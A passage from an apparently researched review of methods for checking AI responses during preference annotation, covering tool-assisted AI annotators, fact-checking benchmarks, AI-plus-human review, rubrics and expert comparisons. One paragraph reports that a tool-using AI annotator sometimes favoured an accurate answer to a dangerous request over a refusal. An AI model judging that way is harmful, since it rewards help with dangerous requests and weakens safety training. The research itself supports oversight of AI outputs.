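| Competition programming | Strong | 38% | 72% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Simple | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | Strong | 88% | 93% |

On factual answers, the better prompt alone brought most of the improvement, and it needed only one extra piece of writing. Searching for evidence on every claim added two more points. It also provides a list of verdicts that a person can review, which a bare choice does not.

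Tools made the most difference for programs. Without them, the annotators did worse than chance because they tended to prefer wrong programs written by GPT-4 to correct ones from another source. Running the code exposed the faults. But on simple programming tasks, where ordinary annotators were already right more than 97% of the time, the tools lowered accuracy by up to nine points. They also did not beat the strong prompt on a set of school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had got wrong.

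The fixed steps also mattered. GPT-4o did no better when the researchers simply gave it access to web search and a code interpreter. The fact-checking tool has no separate test of whether a website is reliable, and depends on the language model's reading of the search results.

On general chat and safety questions, the system left the choice to the ordinary annotator 74% of the time and lost less than two points of accuracy. Findeis and colleagues examined 30 of its mistakes on these questions. In nine, it had used the wrong tool, and in some of these it chose the more accurate answer to a dangerous request over a refusal. In 18, the annotator was wrong both with and without tools, and six of those also involved fact-checking a request that the model should have refused. The researchers suggest checking for such requests first.

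### Newer models on hard claims

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the pairs in that test differed by a few planted errors. In the more recent JSFactCheckBench, Niwa and colleagues asked six models to judge whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or did neither. Four were open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the others were OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. The scores below are macro-F1, which weights the three verdicts equally. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scores about 0.31.

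| What the model received with the claim and date | Open models | GPT-5.1 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.42–0.49 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| The deciding passage | 0.67–0.75 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| A long extract from the right page | 0.58–0.68 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Extracts from up to ten pages | 0.52–0.62 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Evidence helped every model, but scores fell when the models had to find the relevant part themselves. The two commercial models still did well when choosing among ten pages, while most of the open models did worse. Even the task in the last row is easier than real fact-checking, because the researchers had already run the searches and made sure the extracts included the passage the human annotators cited.

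Every model did worse on claims that answered the question directly than on supporting details. With a long extract from the right page, GPT-5.1 judged 71% of the direct answers and 75% of the details correctly. For Sonnet 5 the figures were 67% and 77%. A typical pair contains five or six direct answers. A model that judges each one correctly 71% of the time, with independent errors, would get all of them right for only about 15% of pairs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may do better.

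The open models also judged claims much less strictly when given the whole response. LLM-jp-4, for example, marked 54% of claims as supported when given the deciding passage. When Niwa and colleagues added the question and the full response, it marked 93% as supported, despite instructions to judge only the claim. It seems to have treated the rest of the response as evidence. Anyone using a small model therefore has to choose between including context that can make the model too lenient and leaving it out, which makes claims easy to misread.

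### Checking only some of the claims

People can save time by checking only the claims most likely to decide the comparison. Checking only the direct answers in JSFactCheckBench would take one annotator about 17 minutes per pair instead of 68. Annotators can identify these claims fairly reliably, as two new annotators agreed with the original importance labels on 96% of a sample. However, only 70 of the 250 false claims were direct answers, so 72% of the errors would go unnoticed. That may be acceptable if a user mainly needs to know whether calling an ambulance is free. It is a poor choice when an error in a detail could cause harm, such as a wrong dose for a correctly recommended medicine.

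Another option is to check only the points on which the responses contradict each other. For the Pisa passages, that means checking the number of storeys, which takes a few minutes instead of 87 and could well decide the comparison. But the annotator would never check claims that appear in only one passage, such as the one about sabotage.

A third option is to have an AI check everything and pass the cases it is unsure about to people. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checker 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that agreed as a measure of confidence. When no more than 62% of the runs agreed, human raters decided. This left people with 280 sentences to check, about 15% of the total.

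| Who judged the sentences | Accuracy on all 1,918 |
|---|---|
| Human majority | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the doubtful sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with machine-found evidence for the people | 91.3% |

The combination beat both people and the AI because people judged 71.3% of the doubtful sentences correctly, compared with the AI's 60.5%. But nobody checks the AI's confident verdicts, so its mistakes there remain. Going by the published figures, about 125 errors remained among the 1,638 sentences that people never saw, and about 43 among those they judged with evidence. Better human work on the doubtful sentences could therefore remove only about a quarter of the remaining errors. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how common such mistakes are.

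Some projects might instead send a pair for checking only when two annotators disagree about it. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs twice, once by comparing the responses and once by rating each from 1 to 5. How much the students disagreed about a pair in one format was only weakly correlated with how much they disagreed in the other (0.2), so changing the question would send a largely different set of pairs for checking. This method also misses pairs on which both annotators make the same mistake, because they agree with each other.

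### Rubrics and quick comparisons

A rubric splits a judgement into separate criteria and leaves a record of how a response got its score. Making that record takes time, and *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that it doesn't always lead to better judgements. In the study, 51 practising lawyers assessed work on 30 legal tasks, such as revising a contract clause or drafting questions for jurors. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the work at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored three pieces against a rubric written by legal experts or compared the same three pieces in pairs.

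| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |
| How often the better piece came out ahead (ties count half) | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Match with the intended order after pooling all lawyers (1 is perfect) | 0.91 | 0.15 |

This is the strongest evidence that quick comparisons can be good. A single comparison was right only two times in three, but the errors largely cancelled out when the researchers combined several lawyers' choices. The study somewhat overstates the time comparisons save, because each piece appeared in two of the three pairs and the lawyers were partly rereading. Comparing two unfamiliar documents would take longer than 1.92 minutes.

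Length accounts for much of the result. Better pieces were usually longer, so Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker pieces to reverse the difference in length and collected 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' advantage over chance was associated with length. Without that share, the lawyers' success rate would fall from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the rubric's 54%. The estimate assumes that being longer helps a strong piece as much as being shorter hurts it. It may also overcorrect, because thorough legal analysis often has to be long.

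The quality levels differed in six ways: depth of analysis, attention to exact wording, completeness, clarity of reasoning, willingness to take a position, and handling of ambiguity. An experienced lawyer can often recognise these differences by reading. The researchers did not plant false statements or invented court cases, so the study did not measure how many factual errors a two-minute comparison would catch.

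The rubrics may have done badly partly because they measured things other than the six qualities. When two pieces of different quality met the same criterion, they received the same number of points about three-quarters of the time. A rubric designed around the six qualities might have separated the pieces better. Yang and colleagues also point out that a rubric shows why one piece beat another, which a set of preferences can't do.

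Comparisons have no such clear advantage over simple ratings. Two of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students chose the same answer for 59% of pairs when they compared responses directly, and for 54% when the researchers inferred their choices from separate ratings. After correcting for chance, agreement was almost equal (0.40 and 0.38). The same student's choices in the two formats matched only 60% of the time. These students had deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant, whereas the lawyers judged work in their own profession.

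### Training on the verdicts themselves

After an annotator has spent 68 minutes on 23 claims, ordinary preference training uses only the name of the winner. A developer could get more from the same work by training on the verdicts. One simple reward would be

reward = supported claims − λ × refuted claims

Here λ is the number of true claims needed to make up for one false one. For the Alpaca and Vicuna biographies that Min and colleagues scored, Vicuna's longer texts score higher when λ is 0.5 (18 − 13.5 = 4.5, against 7 − 5 = 2), while Alpaca's shorter ones score higher when λ is 1 (−3 against −9). The developer has to choose λ explicitly, whereas an annotator who gives a preference label makes this choice without stating it.

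Claim verdicts can also show where a response went wrong. The annotators for JSFactCheckBench marked the smallest false part of each refuted claim, and the splitting rules in Dentan and colleagues' dataset tie every claim to exact words in the answer. Training could then discourage a wrong date without discouraging the rest of the sentence. However, a reward based only on facts doesn't measure whether the response is readable or relevant, and with a large λ, a model learns to say very little.

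The case for training on claim verdicts is plausible but rests more on reasoning than on measured results. The closest evidence comes from rubrics. Yang and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained with rubric scores followed instructions better than models trained with preference-based rewards. In their own study, however, lawyers' rubric scores barely recovered the intended order of quality, so such a reward depends heavily on the choice of criteria. Predicting some of WebGPT's extra annotations also did not help its reward model much.

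### Paying experts

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of professional work for which OpenAI used expert comparisons. The test's tasks come from 44 occupations and take a professional seven hours on average. Experts in the relevant occupation read the request and any reference files, ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work, and gave detailed reasons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

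The main results used nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks. If each comparison takes an hour, evaluating one model takes 1,980 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. Ranking several pieces together would reduce that total. Yang and colleagues assume that lawyers recruited through a data company cost $125 an hour, so a two-minute comparison would cost about $4, compared with $125 for an hour-long one.

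The extra time did not produce much more agreement. The GDPval experts agreed 71% of the time. In the legal study, where a comparison took about a thirtieth as long, a lawyer's choice matched the majority of the others in 66% of cases. The two figures measure slightly different things. GDPval's experts also judged style and formatting as well as correctness, so they may have found the same errors but disagreed about taste.

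OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time. It is much cheaper, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute. Experts also still need evidence, as the errors of Huang's specialists show. Their time is probably best spent on passages that someone else has already found, and on questions that ordinary annotators can't answer even with the source.

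### Matching the method to the response

Someone has to sort the pairs carefully before choosing a method, because several of the mistakes Findeis and colleagues examined began with a tool that did not suit the prompt.

| Kind of response | Suitable method | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Programs and mathematics with a known answer | Run tests or check the result automatically | Faults the tests don't cover, and readability |
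| Factual answers on well-documented subjects | An AI annotator with search, with people judging doubtful claims | The AI's confident mistakes |
| Factual answers on obscure or changing subjects | People check the direct answers, using passages found by machine | Most errors in supporting details |
| Requests that may be dangerous | Apply the safety policy first, then compare the acceptable responses | Time spent classifying requests |
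| Stories, tone and general writing quality | Several quick comparisons per pair | A record of the reasons |
| Professional work that depends on judgement | Expert comparisons, with a rubric where someone must audit the result | Number of labels |

Many responses belong in more than one row. An answer about a child's fever may need a clear and calm tone, a correct dose, and a warning about when to see a doctor. Parents could compare two such answers for tone in a couple of minutes. A pharmacist should check the dose against the official guidance, and a paediatrician should decide which symptoms the warning must mention. Collecting these labels separately costs more than collecting one overall choice, but it limits the expensive expert work to a few sentences.
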